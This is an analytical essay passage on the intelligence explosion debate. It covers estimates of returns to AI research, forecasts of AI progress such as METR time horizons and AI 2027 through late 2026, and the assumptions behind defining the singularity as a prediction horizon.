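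Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, put more weight on the half of the range that favors an explosion and argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more doubtful. Its estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models also fall on both sides of 1, and it describes the data on research inputs and outputs as very imperfect. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, in which Davidson and Houlden gave their estimate, complained that half the inputs to another figure in that paper were guesses by five AI lab employees. The commenter worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

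Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes a problem with the equation itself, which treats thinking as the only input although AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the chips of a thousand would spend most of their time waiting to run them. The model therefore overstates the case for an explosion unless better software greatly reduces the computing power those experiments need.

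Whether this would happen depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four leading AI companies. They found that labour could readily replace computing power when they fitted the data one way, but not when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Both methods are reasonable, and the choice between them affects the forecast more than most of the numbers in it.

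### Thorstad's doubts and the replies

Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reasons to believe in such growth in the first place. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures.
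3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Energy, money and the laws of physics limit improvements in hardware.
5. Intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad then examines two arguments on the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed to Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same relationship would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

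In Bostrom's model, AI becomes a thousand times as intelligent in 17.9 months and infinitely intelligent in 18. Bostrom assumed that constant human effort would double AI's capability every 18 months, so each further unit of improvement gets easier. Once AI supplies the effort, this gives $p = 2$. Thorstad objects that historical effort was not constant, because keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

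Thorstad is right about Bostrom's assumption, but his figures don't rule out an explosion. Jones's equation already includes growing difficulty, as $\beta$, and growth still accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. An 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. That gives roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. Davidson and colleagues get a similar figure for computing power per dollar. They add that the figure would be lower counting only intellectual work, since chip research also needs expensive equipment, and that it should fall as chips approach physical limits.

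The fifth reason also depends partly on the scale. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. Those ratings are logarithmic, so the same record shows exponential gains in the odds of winning. This answers him only in part, because he also cites linear gains in protein folding and weather prediction. Ord concedes that the models based on Jones's equation describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. They don't show whether a vast amount of labour at today's level of intelligence would produce something much smarter.

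Thorstad's strongest objection is that evidence from one stretch of a curve can't establish what happens over many orders of magnitude. Ord, who takes an explosion seriously, reaches almost the same conclusion from the mathematics. But the objection also limits how confidently anyone can rule an explosion out. A lack of evidence for sustained growth doesn't justify Thorstad's claim that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. It justifies a low probability only if one starts with a low probability, and people disagree about what the starting probability should be.

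### Ceilings and shortest loops

The limits on how far and how fast growth could go are easier to estimate than the course it will take. Davidson and colleagues separate three feedback loops, in which AI can write better software, design better chips, or run the factories and robots that make more chips. The table gives their rough estimates for each loop on its own.

| Loop | Main delay at present | Chance that it accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
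|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | $10^{12}$ |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce enough new chips | 65% | $10^{6}$ |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | $10^{5}$ |

The ceiling for chip technology comes mostly from physics. Under Landauer's limit, any ordinary computer must use a minimum amount of energy whenever it erases information. The ceiling for chip production is based on energy captured on Earth, and collecting all of the Sun's output would raise it by another factor of a billion. The software figure is much less certain. It depends on the assumption that the first AI to match top human experts will need about $10^{29}$ calculations to train, while a human brain learns with about $10^{24}$. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore improve software by a factor of $10^5$, and Davidson and colleagues guess that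 a further factor of $10^7$ might be possible.

They also estimate the highest conceivable speed. Effective compute used for training has recently doubled about every three months. They think it could in theory double every day or so, though delays and physical limits could easily prevent that.

A factor of $10^{12}$ is about 40 doublings. Software would therefore need roughly 40 days to reach its ceiling at one doubling a day, or roughly ten years at the recent growth rate of effective compute. This makes a takeoff that reaches the ceiling within hours very unlikely. Davidson and colleagues also consider Bostrom's scenario of minutes, hours or days unrealistic, because training alone takes months. But a hard takeoff that lasts a few months remains possible.

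An error in the software ceiling affects the shortest possible time much less than it affects the final level. If the ceiling is wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, the number of doublings changes from 40 to 30 or 50, and the shortest possible time changes by only ten days. The final level, however, could be anywhere within a millionfold range.

Growth may also stop well below any physical ceiling. Ord lists several lower limits it could hit, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, and skills for which there is too little training data. The growth equation contains none of these limits unless someone adds them, and nobody knows which one AI would reach first. Forecasters who agree on the physical ceiling and the shortest loop can still disagree about whether AI will reach that ceiling in months,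 in decades or at all, because that depends on the feedback at levels of capability that nobody has yet observed.

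## How forecasts of AI progress have fared since 2025

There is nevertheless evidence from the early stages of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic estimates that AI led about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026, up from almost none in February. If foresight fails as AI takes over the research, forecasts for 2025 and 2026 should have been less accurate than technology forecasts usually are.

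### From one hour to 27

Forecasters rely heavily on METR's task time horizon, the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI model has a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR times skilled people on over a hundred software tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve to its chance of success at each task length.

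METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models scored about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026).

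The table starts from one hour in March 2025 and continues at four rates for twenty months. The two middle rates come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Some forecasters were using the last rate by early 2026.

| Period behind the estimate | Doubling time | Implied task time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | 7 months | 7 hours |
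| 2024 | 185 days | 10 hours |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 23 hours |
| Up to early 2026 | 4 months | 32 hours |

Forecasts that extended the long-term trend were too low by a factor of nearly four, but switching to the latest pace in August 2025 would have brought them within about 15% of the actual result.

An error of a factor of four after twenty months is about what Farmer and Lafond's formula predicts. In their data, technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. For a technology that doubles every seven months, with six years of past data, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 3.8 after twenty months. This applies their results to a faster technology than most of those they studied, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the error was not obviously larger than normal for a technology that improves so quickly.

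This comparison is flawed because METR changed the tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model solves nearly all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any task in the set, so the estimate depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on the model's results. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from the new set, which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains.

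The change in tasks could have raised or lowered the figure. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, a longer version of the old set would have given more than 27 hours. METR also has to estimate how long people need for some tasks instead of timing them. If those estimates were all 50% too high, the true figure would be 18 hours.

But the seven-month trend had already proved too slow on the earlier tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra cited an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The trend implied three hours. A month before the post, Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 as her 20th and 80th percentiles, and she now thought this was too low. METR's November figure was close to her original prediction, but it was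 based on new tasks, so we can't tell how much credit the prediction deserves.

METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had reported that pace early in 2026, when METR's previous change of tasks also made progress look faster. The post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

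The trend seems to have changed around 2024 and then stayed fairly steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* connects the change to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed those models, so AI taking over the research did not cause the change that made the seven-month forecast wrong. The doubling time may have shortened a little since, from 4.4 months to 3.6, but the changes in the tasks could account for that.

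The same proportional gain in task time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about two and thirty minutes, a task's length made little difference to its difficulty for AI, but outside that range longer tasks were steadily harder. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models had already passed this easier range by March 2025, which makes the later acceleration more impressive. The finding also illustrates Ord's point that the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used.

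The 27-hour figure applies only to work with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Even a perfect forecast of the task time horizon would not have shown how good AI would be at choosing what to research.

### A speed-up that outsiders couldn't see

METR studied the research process more directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

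The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models have improved on it about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain.

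A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the work of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
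2. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, four times the labour only doubles the pace. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about twelvefold. That fits Cotra's calculation, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the second step of the calculation relies on a simple assumption about how labour and computing power combine.

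Few forecasters had expected this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people had not expected the higher figure, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

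These forecasters seem to have been wrong mainly about the present, so their error doesn't necessarily show that their prediction horizon for the speed of AI research had shrunk to less than three months. The acceleration was already under way in August, but outsiders couldn't see it because it is clear only when one includes models that Anthropic had not released. Even people with access disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

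Secrecy is a different obstacle from the one Vinge had in mind, because disclosure would remove it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Secrecy may get worse as companies depend more on their own unreleased AI for progress, because they will have more to lose by revealing how the process works.

### AI 2027 and its grades

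The best-known forecast of recursive self-improvement is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the group, says that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely date for the intelligence explosion. But his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, so the piece suggests treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

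In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). The table gives three of these predictions. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which models fix problems in real software.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
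| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months. Their median forecasts were slower than the scenario, so this is a respectable result.

The percentage is between 58% and 66% when averaged over categories of prediction, and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. On METR's coding measure, actual progress was slightly ahead of the curve the authors' model produced, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

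*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favorable and put reality about one month behind the scenario, though it added that the first predictions were the easiest to verify. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more critical and finds the scenario's task lengths more than a hundred times too long at an 80% success rate, based on data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The comparison is partly unfair, because the scenario's numbers follow METR's tests, and METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work. But the gap is a good reason not to infer from success on the tests that AI is transforming research at the same rate.

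Another critic, El Louadi (2025), took the lack of visible acceleration as evidence against the whole idea. He wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years had produced "exactly zero instances" of what Good described, and that progress depended entirely on resources under human control. A year later, he was still right in the strict sense that no AI had improved itself without people. His claim that AI contributed nothing to the pace of progress held up less well, since METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, the month before he published.

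The forecasters have revised their forecasts in both directions. These changes are harder to follow because the table covers different milestones. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, even if it had to rely on the AI alone.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
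|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

Small changes in the assumptions can produce swings of this size. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours, requires about eleven doublings, which would take five years at the slower rate and less than four at the faster one.

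Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder must handle, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the task length AIs can handle doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which task length is the right one, or whether any finite length would be enough. So they could predict METR's measure very well and still be wrong by years about the date of full automation.

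After METR's assessment, the group tried several methods, whose central estimates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extrapolate the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, they will share the error.

### What experts expected

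Surveys of forecasters give a broader test than one group's scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. The respondents also predicted only about half of the combined revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Neither error suggests that progress had become unforeseeable, but the questions looked no more than about a year ahead, and AI was still doing little of the AI research.

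Bio Anchors, Cotra's older model for estimating when AI would become transformative, underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. The model's forecasts of company spending and computing prices were close. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the true figure was 200%, according to the retrospective. Over five years, 30% a year gives a factor of about 4, and 200% a year gives 243. Cotra had taken the lower number mainly from a single study of one image-recognition task.

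This matters for the question of a horizon because AI systems doing research would produce better algorithms. Forecasters did well on spending and hardware, for which they had long records, but badly on the rate of discovery. Recursive self-improvement would make the outcome depend more on that rate. However, the error came from sparse data, later research corrected it, and people were making the discoveries at the time.

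Experts expect foresight to get worse once AI does the research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed on the path to AI systems that develop AI on their own, and most expected models to become very good at coding first. Their predictions diverged on what would happen once such systems existed, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

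One scientist at a leading company defended the word "singularity," saying, "I view it as an event horizon." The scientist couldn't picture what it would be like to have built something that improves itself so quickly.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and one in seven agreed. They found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject is silly probably declined, so "20 of 25" is not a good estimate of opinion in the field.

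The experts' forecasts would diverge if there were a horizon at the point where AI takes over, but they would also diverge if the experts had no data from beyond that point and fell back on different assumptions. Their disagreement also doesn't prove that foresight is impossible, because one of them may have good reasons and turn out to be right.

One of the group's forecasts held up fairly well. Seventeen of its 25 members expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use, and a year later the main evidence of the acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models.

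### The mathematics of 2026

The AI mathematics results of 2026, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and its release of 722 papers, surprised nearly everyone. The lesson for forecasting depends partly on whether forecasters were wrong about when such results would come, what kind of results they would be, or both.

*My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list of what AI would and wouldn't do by the end of 2027, predicted that AI would still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". In 2025, an AI 2027 co-author commented on the list and thought this prediction more likely than not to be right. If an AI model's solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics counts as a breakthrough, the prediction failed at least fifteen months before the end of 2027. The solution was hardly an accident, since OpenAI had set the model to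 work on exactly those problems.

AI 2027 was arguably wrong about the kind of progress too. In its scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research, and the great discoveries follow from what those systems build. But AI was solving famous problems while people still led most of the research at Anthropic. Field's interviewees did better on this point in 2025. They expected AI to get good at coding and mathematics before AI development, though they gave no dates.

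Altman's forecast that 2026 would bring systems able to figure out novel insights was right about the date, but it was too vague to count as a prediction of what happened, because a minor new theorem would also have satisfied it. A week before the Millennium Prize solution, OpenAI's own researchers still expected none. They underestimated the chance of success, but they knew what kind of success it would be because they had chosen the problems.

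The clearest misses were about timing and scale. The kind of progress was easier to foresee. AI companies train models by rewarding answers that they can check automatically, and a computer can check a proof, so there was reason to expect early progress in mathematics.

Sceptics' forecasts have been further off. The same list predicted that AI would not start to outperform most AI researchers or coders by the end of 2027. That deadline is still a year away, but on METR's coding and optimization tasks, models already usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

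All these forecasts cover a period in which people still led most AI research. Forecasters who updated often were roughly right about task time horizons, and several of the larger errors came from old data or secrecy. This record is good evidence against the idea that forecasting fails as soon as AI contributes substantially to research. But Vinge's strong claim applies only once superhuman minds exist, and no forecast has yet been tested under that condition.

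If foresight were instead fading gradually, there should be early signs, with outcomes falling outside forecasters' stated ranges more and more often and by larger margins. The result that Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance might be an early example. But a well-calibrated forecaster gets a surprise of that size about once in twenty-five forecasts, and METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the surprise may have been smaller than it looked.

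### Forecasters that improve too

Forecasters may also get better, because AI systems can forecast. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from its own predictions. One part searches for evidence, and another turns the evidence into probabilities. Once the outcome is known, the system uses it to retrain the second part. It also records lessons about what worked and generates harder questions of the kind it tends to get wrong.

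The system ranked first for three weeks in a row on FutureX, a contest in which AI systems predict events in the coming week. In the researchers' own tests, it answered about 72% of multiple-choice questions correctly, no better than some of its rivals. Its advantage came mostly from better probabilities and from narrower ranges on numerical questions.

FutureX ranks AI systems against each other, so first place there doesn't show that a system can beat skilled people. ForecastBench also includes human forecasters, and the best of them were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best AI model (lower is better). The gap was small and shrinking, and models have improved a lot since then.

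These systems learn quickly because their questions resolve quickly. Chen and colleagues' system forecasts one day ahead, so it can learn from hundreds of outcomes in a month. A five-year forecast of AI progress takes five years to check, and by then the process may have changed. Skill at short-range questions might carry over to long-range ones, but that would be difficult to know in advance.

A forecaster can also improve and still predict less far ahead, because the process it forecasts is speeding up. Suppose today's best forecaster can predict ten generations of AI ahead, and each generation takes a year. If AI then doubles the forecaster's range to twenty generations but cuts the generation time to three months, the range falls from ten years to five. The range in years would grow only if forecasting improved by a larger factor than the speed of research, and nobody has measured whether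 it does.

Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues published their latest dates with a call to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. If governments believed the forecast and slowed development, the systems would arrive later than predicted. The forecast could also persuade companies to hurry, and the systems would then arrive sooner.

A forecaster can allow for this if the reaction is gradual. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be 80% if nobody published anything, but publishing a probability $p$ leads governments to slow AI enough to reduce the chance to

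$$0.8 - 0.5p.$$

Publishing 80% would then make the true chance 40%. The forecaster has to publish a number that is still correct after people react to it. Solving $p = 0.8 - 0.5p$ gives about 53%.

Sometimes no probability would remain correct once published. Suppose governments do nothing if the published probability is 50% or lower, which leaves the true chance at 80%. If it is higher, they impose a strict pause, which reduces the chance to 10%. Any number the forecaster publishes will then be wrong, even if the forecaster understands the technology and the governments perfectly. This problem doesn't depend on how intelligent AI is, and it would disappear if the forecaster kept the number private.

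Lifland and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. But a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition holds. If governments impose a pause, we will never find out whether a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise have arrived in 2027.

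## What the event-horizon definition assumes, and whether it settles anything about the path

No forecast can test Vinge's strong claim until superhuman minds exist. In the meantime, one can examine what people take for granted when they define the singularity as the point past which nobody can foresee the future. For that phrase to pick out a single event in history, and for the usual conclusions to follow from it, six things have to be true:

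- The forecaster is an unaided human of today.
- The boundary is sharp.
- Foresight fails on every question at once.
- The loss is permanent.
- People could foresee the future before the boundary.
- Nothing that people do beforehand shapes what happens afterwards.

A black hole's event horizon is sharp, and it is permanent for anyone who stays outside it, so the comparison makes those two assumptions seem natural. It supports the other assumptions much less.

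### Horizons belong to observers

Vinge and Kurzweil both said the future would be unpredictable to a particular kind of observer. Kurzweil meant people without enhancements, and Vinge told Blaschke that he meant anyone "on our side of the singularity". People often drop this qualification when they repeat the definition, which makes the future sound unknowable to any observer.

Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He said that people can reach such a horizon at many different points and that its position keeps shifting. The horizon at sea also depends on the observer, since someone on a beach can see a little under five kilometres across the water and someone on a 100-metre cliff can see about 36, and it recedes as either of them moves towards it. Chislenko thought that the singularity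 had already come for most people, because nobody had a good model of where modern civilization was heading and most people had never tried to build one. But he thought that large research organizations might model it more and more accurately.

A black hole's event horizon hides the interior only from observers who stay outside, but it hides it from all of them, however good their instruments are. A forecaster's horizon can move when the forecaster gets better data, a better theory or help from an AI. The comparison therefore supports the idea that some observers can't see what others can, but not the idea that no improvement would help them.

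Vinge agreed in 1998 that a person who became greater than human would be more correct to see the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" partly because "horizon" suggests that the same traveller continues on the other side. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, where the difference is so large that it seems odd to say the embryo passed a horizon. This is a fair reply to people who hope to keep up by enhancing themselves, since they may not be the same people afterwards. It doesn't apply to people who stay as they are and ask a machine for its forecast.

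### An exact edge, on every question

Past forecasts show no exact edge like a black hole's, since errors usually grow gradually as forecasts extend further ahead. A prediction horizon may fall on a definite date, but that date depends partly on the choice of baseline, and a stricter baseline gives an earlier date.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, allowed that the transition to the singularity might take years and that people might disagree about when it began and ended. He also recalled a 1982 AI conference where someone in the audience thought that one version of it, in which people and their technology gradually form a kind of superorganism, had happened centuries ago. An unnoticed crossing fits the black-hole comparison, because a traveller who crosses an event horizon feels nothing. But if people crossed centuries ago and went on making useful forecasts,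 the crossing can't have ended all foresight.

Outsiders can still measure a black hole's mass, charge and spin, so even physics doesn't support the idea that foresight fails on every question at once. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that predictability is a matter of degree and varies from one aspect of the future to another. It also doesn't have to decline with time. You may have no idea where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but be confident that after five hours she will be at her destination.

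He also suggests one way the distant future could be easier to foresee than the near future. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines which corner fills first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. If the conjecture is true, a forecaster could use the laws of physics to work out some of what will eventually be possible without knowing the order of the inventions, but not what people would do with those capabilities.

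In 1998 Bostrom made a more specific forecast about the world after the singularity. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space as a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the volume anyone can reach this way grows at most with the cube of time. A sphere that expands at a steady speed has eight times as much volume after 2,000 years as after 1,000. The reachable space, and roughly the amount of matter in it, therefore doubles only three times in that thousand years, however intelligent the minds inside it are.

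This forecasts a growth rate beyond Vinge's wall. It covers raw materials, not what superhuman minds would do with them, and Sandberg notes that growth in knowledge or culture might not run into the same limit. But people can make this forecast without being as intelligent as a superintelligence.

### After the boundary and before it

People who stay outside a black hole never find out what happened inside, at least if we ignore Hawking radiation. But people who can't foresee 2040 can observe it when it arrives, if they are still alive, and try to forecast the next few years from what they see. They might fail, either because the new minds keep changing too quickly or because people can't make sense of what they see. But the claim that they will fail needs a separate argument, since being unable to predict an event doesn't imply that nobody will ever understand its results.

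Forecasts could also be least reliable for the middle of the transition. Suppose forecasters knew that AI capability would level off at a million times its present level, but not whether this would take five years or twenty-five. Their forecast for fifty years ahead would be correct, even though their forecast for ten years ahead could be almost useless. Nobody actually knows the final level, so the example shows only that uncertainty about the path doesn't imply uncertainty about where it ends.

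The definition also suggests that people could predict the future well before the boundary, since otherwise reaching it would be no great loss. Bostrom reports the economist Robert Heilbroner's view that until about the eighteenth century, nearly everyone expected the material conditions of life to stay the same. For most of history this was a good forecast. A farmer in 1200 could probably have described his grandchildren's tools and food better than an engineer in 1900 could have described those of his own grandchildren. If that is right, the horizon for everyday life moved much closer during the industrial era, long before anyone built a computer.

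Forecasters can also be badly wrong about AI while people are still in charge of the research, as some were in 2026 when they misjudged the speed-up at Anthropic. Superhuman minds may make such questions harder to answer, but forecasters have never been able to answer several of them reliably.

The remaining assumption is that nothing done beforehand shapes what follows. It needs a longer discussion because it concerns action as well as knowledge. A useful first question is whether unpredictability belongs in the definition at all.

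### A definition or a claim

In *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list post from September 1997, Bostrom replied to someone who defined the singularity, "as Vinge does", as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. He said that this definition makes the singularity depend on the observer and the moment. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even if progress accelerated immensely and computing power exploded. Two people could therefore live through the same events, and only the worse forecaster would experience a singularity. Bostrom thought "the horizon" would be a better name for what the definition describes.

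The following year, he separated three things that people had called the singularity:

- **Verticality:** technological progress becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates minds far more capable than ours.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody can foresee anything past some point, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe that progress would become vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that people couldn't foresee the results, but Bostrom couldn't tell which of these claims belonged to the definition. He asked what we should say if the first two come true but people turn out to have foreseen the results. We could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one that people should settle to avoid talking past each other.

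Whether unpredictability is part of the definition of the singularity or a claim about superintelligence is a verbal question, but the answer affects what counts as evidence. If unpredictability is part of the definition, it is trivially true that nobody can foresee what comes after the singularity. The factual question is whether a singularity will ever happen, and the usual evidence, such as faster computers and better AI, supports only the arrival of superintelligence. If unpredictability is a claim about superintelligence, the same evidence does bear on whether the singularity will happen, but the claim could be false.

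It is easy to slide from defining the singularity to making claims about what follows it. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) began with the creation of beings who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative way. He then added that events beyond this point are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and concluded that this "almost by definition" makes long-term thinking impractical in a future with a singularity. But the flatworm comparison is a claim about what superhuman beings would be like, so it needs an argument to support it, not just a definition.

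By 1998 Sandberg had distinguished three kinds of singularity. One is a transcension, in which people become something more than human. Another is an inflexion point, at which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The third is a wall or prediction horizon, the date after which things become too strange for us to predict or understand. The first concerns what people become, the second the shape of a growth curve, and the third how much we know, so any of them could happen without the others. For example, a growth curve can pass its inflexion point on a date that everyone predicted.

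Sandberg's 2009 overview lists nine meanings of "singularity", which he sorts into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These groups correspond to the three schools in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim and a strong claim, and observed that the core claims support each other while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law to 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because it requires outguessing superhuman minds. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because such minds should make progress much faster than Moore's law.

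Yudkowsky also demanded that a theory of the singularity have separate premises and conclusions. An old FAQ for extropians defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, and he asked what made that time interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it. Vinge's argument passes this test because it starts from the premise that superhuman minds will take over from human ones and concludes that our foresight will fail. The event-horizon definition alone doesn't pass, because it states the conclusion without the premise.

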